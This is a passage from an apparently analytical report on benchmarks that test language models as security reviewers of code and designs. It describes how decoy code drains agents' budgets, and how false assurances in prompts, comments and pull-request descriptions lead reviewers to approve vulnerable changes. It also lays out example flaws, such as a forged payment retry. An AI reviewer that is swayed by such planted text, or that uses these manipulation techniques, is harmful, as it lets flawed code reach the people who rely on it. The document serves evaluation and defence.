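For Opus 5, the proof-of-exploit prompt reduced false alarms by about 17 percentage points and increased misses by about 12. The sensitivity *d′* and the bias *c* help separate a change in the model's ability from a change in its readiness to flag:

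| Prompt for Claude Opus 5 | *H* | *F* | *J* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.8% | 41.5% | 0.53 | 1.84 | −0.71 |
| Proof of exploit | 83.2% | 24.9% | 0.58 | 1.64 | −0.14 |

The main effect was to raise the model's threshold for an alarm. Youden's index rose slightly while *d′* fell slightly, which is not good evidence that the model became better or worse at recognising flaws.

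The other models show much the same pattern. *d′* can't be calculated for two of the 12, Haiku and Mistral Large, because they have a miss rate of 0.0% with the direct prompt. Among the remaining ten, *d′* rose in five and fell or stayed level in five, and the average change was close to zero. In all ten, *c* moved towards requiring more suspicion, by between 0.56 and 2.2.

Accuracy can rise sharply without much gain in ability. For Opus 4.8, it rose from 53.8% to 75.8%, but the direct prompt had left the model's threshold so low that moving it to the midpoint between the two curves would have raised accuracy to about 72% with no change in *d′*.

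As in the study by Chen and colleagues, *d′* is unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Haiku's miss rate with the direct prompt rounds to 0.0%, so it could be as high as 0.05%. Even then, its *d′* would be higher than that of Opus 5, although Haiku flagged 92% of the safe code. The results for Opus 5 are more reliable because neither of its rates is so extreme.

If the two bell curves are a fair description, no prompt that only moves the threshold will get Opus 5 to AWS's minimum. Keeping both error rates at 10% requires a *d′* of about 2.56. With a *d′* of 1.84, the lowest equal rates of false alarms and misses are about 18% each. The model would have to get better at judging safeguards or get help from something other than its own reading of the code.

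Until then, a team has to choose between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are flawed and Opus 5 makes mistakes at the benchmark's rates. For every 1,000 changes, the proof-of-exploit prompt would miss about two more flaws than the direct prompt and raise about 163 fewer false alarms. The direct prompt would be worth using only if a miss did more than about 70 times as much harm as a false alarm.

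The benchmark overstates the false alarm rate for ordinary code, though, because every safe sample is a decoy. At a 2% base rate, the figures for the direct prompt imply that only about 4% of alarms would be correct. If only one in ten safe changes looked like a decoy, and Opus 5 never flagged the others, about 32% would be correct. To estimate precision on its own code, a team should measure false alarms on a sample of its safe changes as well as on decoys.

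### Pairs from real security fixes

AWS wrote its samples for the benchmark and selected them for difficulty, so the results alone cannot show that models also flag too much real code. The study by Cichoń and Dmitruk suggests that some do. It paired functions from before and after real fixes, and GPT-5.2 usually flagged both versions. But the models saw each function without the rest of its program.

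In *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier benchmarks for covering too few types of weakness and for understating models' ability through unreasonable ground truth. Their own benchmark, ArenaJS, contains whole GitHub projects, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. Even on this more realistic material, according to Livshits, models missed over 75% of the real flaws when the researchers strictly limited false alarms.

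ArenaJS also has a variant with added harmless statements, such as ones that read a file or query a database. The project's website, *SecJS Benchmark*, explains that these show whether a model overreacts to functions unrelated to the flaw. They are a useful addition to a safe twin, which a reviewer may flag because it misunderstood the repair. If a reviewer starts flagging code only after the makers add an ordinary database query, it is reacting to the query itself.

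### Whether running the code would help

The models in AWS's test could only read and answer. A deployed reviewer may also be able to open more files, run the program and try an attack, so it might raise far fewer false alarms. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) warns against treating the results as a direct measure of such products, and AWS agrees that it did not measure them.

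AWS nevertheless doubts that tools would solve the problem, because no exploit can confirm that code is safe. AWS also argues that extra passes would not help, because a model that cannot tell an effective safeguard from an ineffective one will only repeat the same judgment.

AWS is right about failed attacks. As Livshits notes, an automated attacker with a limited budget may never reach the vulnerable part of the program. Agents can fail even when they know about the flaw. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents disclosed reports of real vulnerabilities and asked for an input that would trigger each one. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, succeeded in 58% of cases. A team that treated every failure as evidence of safe code would have cleared the other 42%.

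Agents do better on some other software. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) presents an agent that found and exploited vulnerabilities in 433 of 517 vulnerable JavaScript packages, or about 84%. The best older tool in the comparison confirmed 223.

A failed attack is some evidence that the code is safe. Suppose half of the cases that look suspicious are real flaws, and an agent can never exploit a safe case. If the agent can exploit 58% of the real flaws, a failed attempt lowers the chance that a case is vulnerable from 50% to about 30%. If it can exploit 84%, the chance falls to about 14%. That evidence may be enough to decide which reports a developer should read first, but not to approve a change to a payment system.

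AWS's argument about extra passes is less convincing, because an agent with tools can gather new evidence. In the web shop, it could run a search and look at the query that reaches the database. AWS relied on repeated, independent review to establish which of its samples were safe, so it must think more review can help. The environment-gated cases support its doubts better, because models flagged the code and ignored the network policy next to it, which had the information they needed.

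Another difficulty is that an agent that can run commands might find the answer key. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge the exploitability of known vulnerabilities in software supply chains, runs each agent in an isolated container without the labels. The agents can search the web, but the labels, written by the makers' own security experts, are not public.

### Decoys that compete for effort

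Running code also takes time, and an agent with a fixed budget cannot check everything it suspects. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash looked for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Checking a suspicion used about 11 times as many resources as forming one. In an average run, the model formed 32 suspicions, started checking 24 and abandoned 63% of those checks, completing only about nine.

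The researchers then tested whether maintainers could protect a project by adding safe decoys that use up an attacker's budget. They made 70 test cases from 33 open-source projects and ran five models on each case, once with the original code and once with five decoys added. Each run had a limit of three hours and 300 rounds. A flaw counted only if the agent submitted an input that crashed the program, so the agents got no credit for reporting a decoy.

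All five models found fewer real flaws when the decoys were present, with reductions ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The models used 31% to 52% of their generated text to check decoys, and those that used more also had larger reductions in real flaws found. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash's output identified a suspected decoy, but the model kept returning to it and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a confirmed crash.

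When the researchers added harmless code that did not look vulnerable, Qwen3.8-Flash spent a good deal of effort reading it, but the number of flaws it found fell much less than with the decoys. The extra code alone therefore does not explain the drop seen with the decoys.

Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys helped only partly. The agent spent less effort on decoys, but it still found 37.2% fewer flaws in the projects that had them than in the original projects with the same warning. The warning also reduced the number of flaws it found in the original projects, which had no decoys. As with the proof-of-exploit prompt, making the agent more sceptical also made it miss more real vulnerabilities.

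These losses were measured under one budget, and an agent with more time might recover some of them. The experiment also covered only flaws that crash a program, so it would not have included the missing ownership check in the invoice shop. Test makers who put decoys beside real flaws should publish the time and number of steps they allowed, because a low detection rate may mean the agent ran out of budget before it reached the flaw.

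*Mitigating Vulnerability Leakage from LLMs for Secure Code Analysis* (Gülay, 2025) tested three models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-4) on 400 short pieces of vulnerable C and Python code. The models only read the code. In some cases, detection accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points after Gülay added decoys and made other changes, including adding misleading comments, so the decoys may account for only part of the drop.

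Several real flaws in the same file can also cause misses. In *MultiVulnBench*, Mistral-3.2-24B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.974 on JavaScript files with one vulnerability and 0.577 on files with nine. Nearly all of its reports were still correct (precision was about 1), so the lower F1 means that it found only about 40% of the flaws. All five models tested showed the same pattern of correct but incomplete reports.

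A team may plant flaws in its own code to estimate how many natural ones remain. If the reviewer stops after a few findings, planting 20 flaws may cause it to leave some natural ones out of its report. The estimate could still be right if this affected planted and natural flaws equally, but the reviewer would report fewer natural flaws during the test. The team should therefore also run the reviewer on the unaltered code.

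## Tests with false assurances in comments and pull requests

Misleading text presents flawed code as safe, the reverse of what a decoy does. Three experiments from 2026 measured its effect on reviewers' answers, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, a model flagged 97% of vulnerable files as vulnerable, but only 4% after a false assurance. In the second, by Thornton, misleading comments made no clear difference to any of eight models. In the third, some agents rejected most of the harmful pull requests whatever the description claimed, while others approved most of them when the description contained a certain kind of story.

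### A false assurance in the prompt

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 497 complete source files from real projects, of which 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were patched versions. Half the files were longer than about 700 lines, and the typical patch changed only five lines, so the flaw was usually a small part of what the model read.

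Each model saw each file with five prompts. One was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was not. The stronger of these last two assurances ruled out particular types of vulnerability. It was false for the vulnerable files but true for the patched ones, at least with respect to the repaired flaw. The table compares results under the neutral prompt and the stronger assurance. The last column gives Youden's index, *J*, calculated from the published rates.

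| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral → assured | Patched files flagged, neutral → assured | *J*, neutral → assured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
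| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.08 → 0.18 |

The alarming results in the first column need to be read alongside the second. With the neutral prompt, the models flagged nearly all the files, including 68% to 97% of the patched ones. Adding the assurance made them flag fewer files, both vulnerable and patched. GPT-4o-mini went from classifying almost every file as vulnerable to classifying almost every file as safe, and it barely distinguished vulnerable files from patched ones with either prompt.

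Youden's index rose in all six models. The rise is too small to mean much for GPT-4o-mini, Haiku and DeepSeek V3, but for Sonnet 4.5 it is much larger than chance would produce. The assurance mainly raised the models' threshold for an alarm, which had been so low with the neutral prompt that raising it improved the index.

These rates count any objection to a file, so they are not detection rates in the strict sense. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the model's explanation with the actual patch for every vulnerable file that a model flagged. With the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 identified the real flaw in 54.0% of the files it flagged and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%. With the assurance, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying them by the flag rates gives the share of all vulnerable files in which the model found the right flaw:

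| Model | Right flaw found, neutral | Right flaw found, assured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 52% | about 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 41% | about 44% |

The share of vulnerable files that Sonnet 4.5 flagged fell by 22 percentage points after the assurance, but the model found no fewer of the real flaws. The net drop was in flags it had raised for the wrong reason.

GPT-4o-mini did lose real detections. With the neutral prompt, it flagged 240 files, but most of those flags concerned unrelated problems, so it found fewer than 120 of the real flaws. After the assurance, it identified the right flaw in only eight files. The true loss was therefore less than half the headline figure of 93 points, but it still left the model useless as a reviewer.

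The researchers examined 240 flags on patched files from the neutral prompt, 40 for each model, and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the patched one. For Opus 4.5, 23 of the 40 did. Opus flagged 88% of the patched files, but if those 40 flags are typical, it raised a mistaken flag on only about 37%. The two main causes of mistaken flags were overlooking a safeguard in the code and misstating what the code does. The researchers did not check the flags raised after the assurance in the same way, so the assurance may have suppressed some correct warnings about other bugs.

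A milder suggestion that the code was secure had much less effect on most models. It lowered the share of vulnerable files flagged by 54 percentage points for Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two for each of the other four models.

### Misleading comments in short samples

Thornton put the false claims in the code's comments and did not change the prompt. He wrote the 100 code samples himself, each 15 to 60 lines long with one flaw. The main misleading comments were claims that somebody had already reviewed the code or that another system protected it. The table shows how many answers changed when he added these comments to the bare code.

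| Model | Flaws detected without comments | Missed only with the comments | Missed only without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 12 | 17 |

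The McNemar test gave a *p* above 0.21 for every model, but it had little power to detect a loss. Opus 4.6 changed few answers, and its true loss would have had to be about eight points for an 80% chance of a significant result. The three open models at the bottom changed 22 to 29 answers each and would have had to lose roughly 13 to 15 points for the same chance. All these losses are larger than the five points that Thornton considers important in practice.

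The models' pooled results are more convincing than any single model's. Across 773 comparisons, the models missed 48 flaws only with the comments and 53 only without them. These comparisons are not independent, because every model saw the same samples, but the two counts are close enough that the comments are unlikely to have lowered detection by more than a few percentage points on average. A particular comment could still do harm. With the misleading comment, three models missed a multi-step Java authorization flaw, which resembles the invoice example more than most samples do.

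Thornton also wrote three more elaborate kinds of comment: detailed records of supposed approvals, long accurate remarks that drew attention away from the flaw, and technical arguments that cited real standards. He added these only to the first 30 samples, 21 in Python and nine in JavaScript. The remaining 70 included all 20 Java samples, on which the models performed worst. Without comments, the five commercial models detected 98.0% of the flaws in the first 30 samples and 90.5% in the rest.

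The elaborate comments at first seemed to improve detection by 2 to 11 points because results with them on the first 30 samples were compared with results without comments on the full set. Without comments, Gemini detected 91.9% of all the flaws but 100% of those in the first 30 samples, so it would have appeared to gain eight points even if the elaborate comments had no effect. When Thornton compared the same 30 samples with and without the comments, the difference almost disappeared.

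He concludes that elaborate comments are no more effective than simple ones, but 30 easy samples can't show that. For the McNemar test to give a significant result, a model that detected all 30 flaws without comments would have had to miss at least six once comments were added, a drop of 20 percentage points. The results show only that elaborate comments had no very large effect on easy flaws.

The scoring may also have hidden some of the harm done by misleading comments. A program counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained any of the keywords listed for that flaw. A misleading comment may name a type of flaw to deny it, and a model that repeats the denial can be counted as detecting the flaw. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because he used the same keywords for the code with and without comments, but the code without comments gives the model no denial to repeat.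 He checked 14 answers to samples with elaborate comments and found one that repeated a denial in this way. That suggests the problem is small, although 14 answers are too few to be sure.

### Pull requests with persuasive descriptions

The third experiment uses the suite of pull requests with persuasive descriptions mentioned earlier. To build it, researchers automatically reversed real security fixes, which brought back the vulnerabilities. They presented each change as a pull request with one of 15 kinds of description and kept about 1,000 of the pull requests as a challenge set. The vulnerabilities cover the top ten types in a 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses.

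Eight agents reviewed the pull requests and had to approve or decline each one. They could open files, search the code and read earlier commits and reviews, but they couldn't run the program. The rejection rate includes every refusal to approve, while the security-reason rate includes only those made for a security reason.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the pull requests for every kind of description. The other five agents (Grok Code Fast, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash) rejected fewer than 40% for the three most effective kinds and about half for the least effective ones.

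The security-reason rate mostly ranked the agents in the same order, but it could undercount good findings. Agents often described a memory error correctly without explaining what an attacker could do with it. Such a finding might not count as a security reason, even though a developer could have used it to fix the flaw. The rate can also overcount, because any security objection counts.

Every pull request in the set is harmful, so an agent that rejected everything would have a perfect rejection rate, and the results can't show whether the agents that rejected most would also reject safe changes. Each pull request also has a persuasive description. The most neutral kind is a short, routine note that gives no reason for the change, but it is still meant to avoid scrutiny. The suite can therefore show that an agent does worse with one kind of description than with another, but not how it would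 have done with an honest description or with none.

### Claims a reviewer can and cannot check

The agents did best when the change itself contradicted the description. If a description mentioned new tests and the change contained none, GPT-5.4-nano often noticed and rejected the pull request. It did much worse when the description of the same change referred to a fictitious approval given somewhere else, which nothing in the change could disprove.

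Many claims fall between these two because the reviewer can check them only by looking beyond the changed lines. In the invoice shop, the possibilities look like this:

| Kind of claim | What would settle it | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint itself checks who owns the invoice | The endpoint's code | Read it and see that the claim is false |
| The shared function checks ownership | A different file in the project | Open that file |
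| A separate gateway blocks requests for other customers' invoices | Settings outside the project | Ask for the settings or decline to decide |
| A security specialist has approved the change | Records outside the project | Ignore it when judging whether the code is vulnerable |

A reviewer can't check either of the last two claims from inside the project, but they call for different responses. If the gateway exists, the shop may be safe. The specialist's approval wouldn't protect any invoices even if it were genuine, so the reviewer doesn't need to find out whether the specialist exists.

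The agents often failed on claims of the second kind, although they had the tools to check them. They identified that a change removed a safeguard, repeated the description's claim that another mechanism gave the same protection, and approved the change without looking for that mechanism. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this. GPT-5.5 used its tools more than most agents and rejected many changes whose descriptions did not match the code, but it could still approve such a change if the description gave a coherent technical explanation.

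Whether an agent could check a description's claims explains only part of the results. Descriptions that presented the harmful change as a fix for an ordinary bug were among the three most effective kinds, although an agent could have checked much of that account against the code. Appeals to customers' suffering make no claim about the code's safety, yet Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the pull requests that used them. DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80% of the pull requests that stressed urgency. The makers acknowledge that some of their categories overlap and that some descriptions suit certain changes better than others.

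One striking result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because chance could produce a similar pattern. When a reference to an earlier approval got a harmful change past GLM-5, the agent rejected the same code more than 80% of the time with other descriptions. But GLM-5 rejected most pull requests anyway, so even if its occasional approvals were pure chance, it would have rejected most of those changes on another attempt. Separating the effect of the description from chance would require running each version several times and comparing how often the agent approves it.

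### Why the three results differ

| | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Thornton | The pull-request suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the false claim | The prompt | Comments in the code | The pull request's description |
| Material | Whole files, often hundreds of lines long | Samples of 15 to 60 lines | A change and its repository |
| What counts as success on flawed code | Any "vulnerable" verdict | A keyword for the flaw | Any refusal to approve |
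| Safe code | Patched files | None | None |

Where the claim appears probably matters a good deal. A statement in the prompt comes from whoever assigned the task, and AI developers train models to follow that person. A comment comes from whoever wrote the code under review, who may be mistaken or dishonest. Thornton suggests that training models to give instructions priority over the material they read may explain why comments had so little effect in his study. The experiment with the prompt therefore resembles a situation in which a developer tells an assistant that a file is clean before asking it to look. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who controls only the code and its description.

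The tests also differed in how much evidence the reviewer could see. Static analysis tools could detect the flaw in all of Thornton's samples, and the dangerous operation was never more than a few dozen lines away, so the false comments contradicted a visible pattern that most models recognise at once. A reviewer of a pull request usually sees that a check has disappeared, but may have to search the repository to find out whether another one remains, which makes a false explanation easier to believe.

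Much of the variation in results within two of the experiments came from differences between models. The false assurance in the prompt reduced flags on vulnerable files by 93 points for GPT-4o-mini but by only seven for Opus 4.5, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the pull-request suite, the three best agents outperformed the rest by about 20 points on average. But model strength alone can't explain Thornton's result, because the comments did not clearly reduce detection even for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which detected only 53% of the flaws without them.

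Finally, the scores measure different things. Sonnet 4.5 looks much worse after the false assurance when judged by its flag rate, but it identified about as many real flaws as before. The three results are mostly consistent if misleading text changes a model's willingness to object more than its ability to recognise a flaw. That willingness is hard to see in Thornton's keyword score, because the model only had to list problems, but it determines the outcome when an agent has to approve or reject a pull request. An agent can approve a pull request that introduces a vulnerability even if it would have named the flaw when asked for a list.

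This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments differed in many ways. A direct test would put the same false claim in the prompt, a code comment and a pull request description in turn, use the same flawed and safe code each time, and record both the reviewer's findings and its decision.

### Accuracy on ordinary code

A reviewer that does well on ordinary code may still be misled by false assurances. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of vulnerable files and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4%. After the false assurance, Sonnet still flagged 75.5%, but GPT-4o-mini flagged only 3.6%.

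In *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI models for code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question by editing the code itself. They selected 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless C and C++ functions and edited them to mislead a model without changing what the code does. They tested six language models and UniXcoder, a much smaller model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities.

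UniXcoder did best on the original functions, with an F1 of about 0.85 compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the language models. After the edits, accuracy changed by an average of about 4% for GPT-4o and 6% for UniXcoder, but by about 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on ordinary code correlates little with robustness, and that the two need separate tests.

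The recommendation is sound, though the evidence that accuracy and robustness are uncorrelated is thin. The six language models had nearly the same F1 on the original functions, so their accuracy varied too little to reveal a correlation. The seventh model was the most accurate and also the second most robust. The experiment does show that models with almost equal scores on ordinary code can respond very differently to misleading edits, which a team choosing among them could not have predicted from those scores.

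The edits that worked on all kinds of model included renaming and fake sanitisation, which is code that appears to make an input safe but doesn't. If the web shop's programmers gave the shared function a name that implied it checked ownership, the name might mislead a reviewer just as a comment might.

### Removing the text

The simplest protection is to delete comments and descriptions before the reviewer sees the code. In a second study of two deployed review tools, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that simple false claims almost never helped a harmful change pass review, but text adapted to the tool's objections usually did. They also found that removing the text restored detection wherever the tool had rejected the change without it.

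Thornton's figures don't show that stripping comments either helps or hurts detection. He advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he stripped the misleading ones. But 89% is just DeepSeek's rate on bare code, and its higher rate with misleading comments may have been chance. After stripping, the rate rose from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2 and from 94.0% to 96.9% for Opus 4.6. Some of these gains may come from the easier 30 samples, which the rates for stripped code appear to include more than once.

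A better reason to keep the text is that it can prevent false alarms. In the safe twin of the invoice endpoint, an accurate comment could point to the shared function that checks ownership. Without the comment, a reviewer may not look there and may report a flaw that doesn't exist. Descriptions also explain what a program is supposed to do. A reviewer that isn't told accountants are allowed to read their colleagues' invoices could easily report that access as a flaw. Thornton's study had no safe samples, so it can't show how often stripping the text causes such mistakes.

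A false description can even help the reviewer, because a change that claims to strengthen security but removes a check is a reason to look more closely. In about a quarter of its reviews, Opus 4.7 called the justification fabricated or described the pull request as an attempt at deception. Deleting the description before the review would have kept the model from seeing the contradiction between the claim and the code.

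Removing the text also affects safe and flawed changes differently. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are flawed. If removing the text raises the false alarm rate on safe changes by five percentage points, developers have to investigate 49 more false alarms. If it also restores eight points of detection on flawed changes with misleading text, the reviewer would find only 1.6 more flaws, even if all 20 flawed changes had such text. That might be worthwhile for strangers' changes to code that controls access, where an attack is more likely and a miss is more harmful, but it would not be for every routine change by a trusted colleague.

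### Checking the claims

The makers of the pull-request suite recommend a different approach. The reviewer should first list what the description claims and then test each claim against the change, the surrounding code, the tests, the project's history or outside evidence. For the invoice endpoint, this could work as follows:

1. The reviewer examines the code without comments or a description and reports that the endpoint has no ownership check.
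2. It reads the text and lists the claims that would matter to this finding, such as the claim that the shared function checks ownership.
3. It opens the shared function and looks for the comparison between the invoice's owner and the logged-in customer. A comment in that file which repeats the claim doesn't count as evidence.
4. If it finds a comparison that works, it withdraws the finding and cites the lines. If the comparison is missing, it keeps the finding and adds that the description is wrong.
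5. If the claim depends on something it can't see, such as the gateway's settings, it asks for them or passes the case to a person.

The first step prevents the text from influencing the initial finding, while the later steps still allow accurate text to help. Thornton tried part of this by running each model with and without the comments and combining the findings, which detected 96.1% of the flaws. But this also combines the false alarms, which he did not measure. In the procedure above, the second look can also remove a finding, but only when the code supports removing it.

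Thornton got his highest detection rate, 96.9%, by giving the models warnings from static analysis tools and asking them to verify each one. This shows that a model may confirm a flaw it would not have found by itself. But he had made sure that such tools could detect every flaw in his samples, so the warnings often pointed the model to the actual flaw. Static analysis tools would probably give no warning about the invoice endpoint.

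Telling a reviewer to distrust comments takes less work than checking them. When Thornton told the five commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code, the number of flaws they missed only when misleading comments were present fell from 14 to 4. The models may simply have flagged more code, but the test included no safe samples that could show this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with decoys, a warning to be careful made the agent miss more real flaws, so the effect of such instructions also depends on what the reviewer is suspicious of.

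Checking claims takes more time than distrusting or deleting them, and an agent with a limited budget may run out before checking them all. It should therefore start with the claims that would change its decision. If a pull request lists ten harmless improvements and mentions in passing that an ownership check is no longer necessary, the agent should verify the claim about the ownership check first.

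## Tests of design reviewers

A code reviewer can check many of a description's claims by opening another file, but a design reviewer may have only the document under review, which describes the parts of a system and the messages between them. Often nobody has built the system yet, so the reviewer can't run it either.

If a program never checks who owns an invoice, customers can read each other's invoices. But if a design document doesn't mention that check, the designers may have forgotten it or thought it too obvious to write down. Tests of design reviewers therefore need some cases where the right answer is that the document doesn't contain enough information to tell.

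### A payment notification and its retries

Suppose the web shop uses an outside company to take payments. The design document for the shop's notification service describes these steps:

1. When a customer pays, the payment company sends a message to the service's public web address. The message carries a signature, a code that only someone with the company's secret key can produce.
2. The service checks the signature and rejects the message if it is wrong.
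3. If the shop's database is busy, the service returns an error. The payment company later sends the message to the same address again, marked as a retry.
4. The service accepts retries without checking the signature.
5. The service tells the order system to mark the order as paid. The order system's endpoint has no login, but it accepts connections only from the notification service, which proves its identity with a certificate.

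A summary at the top of the document claims that the service checks the signature on every message.

Step 4 is the planted flaw. An attacker can place an order, send a forged message marked as a retry, and receive the goods without paying. The endpoint in step 5 is a decoy, and the summary is misleading text.

A correct review reports that anyone can forge a payment by marking the message as a retry. It points to step 4 and recommends checking every signature. It may mention that the endpoint depends on the certificate check, but calling the missing login a vulnerability would be a false alarm.

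The review should also point out that the summary contradicts step 4. When a comment contradicts code, the code determines what the program does. But a developer could follow either part of a design document, and one who followed the summary would build a safe service. The test makers should therefore tell the reviewer that the detailed steps are binding. Otherwise, a reviewer that reports only the contradiction is arguably right.

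### When the document leaves the answer open

Small changes to the description of retries produce the other cases in the family:

| What the document describes | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The service accepts retries from the public address without checking the signature | Vulnerable |
| The service checks the signature on retries too | Safe |
| The service stores messages it has already checked, in a place nobody else can write to, and retries them itself without a second check | Safe |
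| The service accepts retries from the public address, with no mention of the signature | Not enough information |

In the last case, the reviewer should ask for the missing fact, which is whether the service checks the signature on retries. A reviewer that only asks for more detail about security hasn't shown that it understood the design. If a reviewer asks the same question about the first version, it has overlooked step 4, and the test makers should not count the question as a detection.

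In the last case, nothing contradicts the summary, so one competent reviewer might accept its claim that the service checks every message, while another might want confirmation. The test makers should leave the summary out of this version or accept both answers.

### Incidents and expert panels as ground truth

Test makers can reconstruct a design from the public report of a real attack. The design before the attack becomes the flawed version, and the design after the repair becomes the safe twin. The attack shows that the flaw was real, but the makers usually have to fill in parts of the design that the report leaves out. Because they know how the attack worked, they may describe the faulty step too plainly. The incident may also be in a model's training data. There may be no published evaluation of language models that uses this method.

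More often, test makers rely on experts, who should work separately at first. For *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark of cloud infrastructure settings written by language models, three engineers scored a sample of scenarios without seeing each other's ratings. Their disagreements limited the benchmark's use of its model judge. An outside researcher later found that most of the released prompts already specified the security state the model should produce, contrary to the paper's first version.

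If the experts answer fixed questions, such as whether a design has a particular flaw, the test's makers can report Cohen's kappa. If each expert writes a list of threats, the makers can't calculate kappa, because nobody can count the threats that both experts left out. They can instead report the share of the listed threats that appear on both lists. If one expert lists 10 threats, another lists 12, and 8 are on both lists, the experts have found 14 different threats and agree on 57% of them.

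The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many threats exist. By the same reasoning as Mills's formula, the total is 10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15, so the experts may have missed one. The true number is probably higher, because experts tend to find the same easy threats.

### Formal models as ground truth

For a small protocol, a formal model can provide stronger evidence. Tamarin, a widely used program for analyzing such models, takes a property that should always hold and a set of rules that describe the protocol. The modeled attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay, drop and compose messages, but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin tries to prove the property or find an attack that violates it.

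For the payment service, the property could be:

*Whenever the shop marks an order as paid, the payment company has previously confirmed payment for that order.*

Tamarin should find the forged retry with the original step 4 and prove the property for the safe twin. The proof would be much better evidence of safety than a failed attack, because it covers every attack that the model allows.

However, the proof is reliable only if the model matches the design. If the modeller assumes that the service checks retries, Tamarin will verify the flawed design as safe. If the modeller leaves out the certificate in step 5, the decoy becomes a real flaw in the model. The modeller also has to show that an honest payment can go through, because a shop that never marks any order as paid also satisfies the property.

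A person should therefore compare the protocol model with the document. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model drafts a structured account of the protocol and a person reviews it before the formal check. Someone must also decide which properties to check. *SecGoal* (2026) tested whether language models can extract security goals from the documents of 15 widely used protocols, and found that they tend to catch most of the goals but also include many statements that are not goals.

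Formal models can cover more than cryptographic protocols. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) includes a benchmark with written specifications and formal models of 29 application protocols, most of them from makers of connected devices and mobile products. These are closer to the payment service than cryptographic protocols are.

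### Planted flaws in protocol descriptions

In *MASTA*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in written protocol descriptions and used Tamarin to establish the correct answers. From 10 protocols, they made 38 flawed variants and 101 variants with harmless changes. Language models helped write the variants, and a human expert checked them.

Each system had to turn the description into a formal model, which Tamarin then checked. A flaw counted as detected if Tamarin disproved at least one of the properties that the flaw should break. The researchers compared their own system, MASTA, with three general coding agents. The last column shows how well Tamarin's verdicts on each system's models of the original protocols matched its verdicts on the reference models. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

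| System | Planted flaws detected | Agreement on original protocols |
|---|---|---|
| MASTA with Qwen 3.5-plus | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.961 | 0.534 |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.866 | 0.526 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 0.753 | 0.594 |

MASTA's perfect detection score is less impressive alongside the second column. A badly built model may violate a property for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw, and this would still count as a detection. On one protocol, MASTA scored 0.00 for agreement on the original version but still got a perfect score for detecting the flaws planted in that protocol.

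The 101 harmless variants could have revealed such false alarms, but their score measures only whether the system's model includes the changed messages, not whether Tamarin wrongly reports a flaw. The experiment therefore gives no false alarm rate. It also provides little evidence of how well a language model would spot the flaws by reading, since Tamarin did the checking.

### Lists of required threats

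Most evaluations of design review concern threat modelling, in which engineers list what an attacker could do to a system. The test makers list the threats a model should find in each design and count how many it finds. For the payment service, the list would include the forged retry.

A generic checklist can do well on such a test. Almost any list of advice for web services includes forged messages and missing authentication, and a lenient judge could match the item on forged messages to step 4. Testing on the safe twin as well reveals the problem, because the checklist would be the same for both versions.

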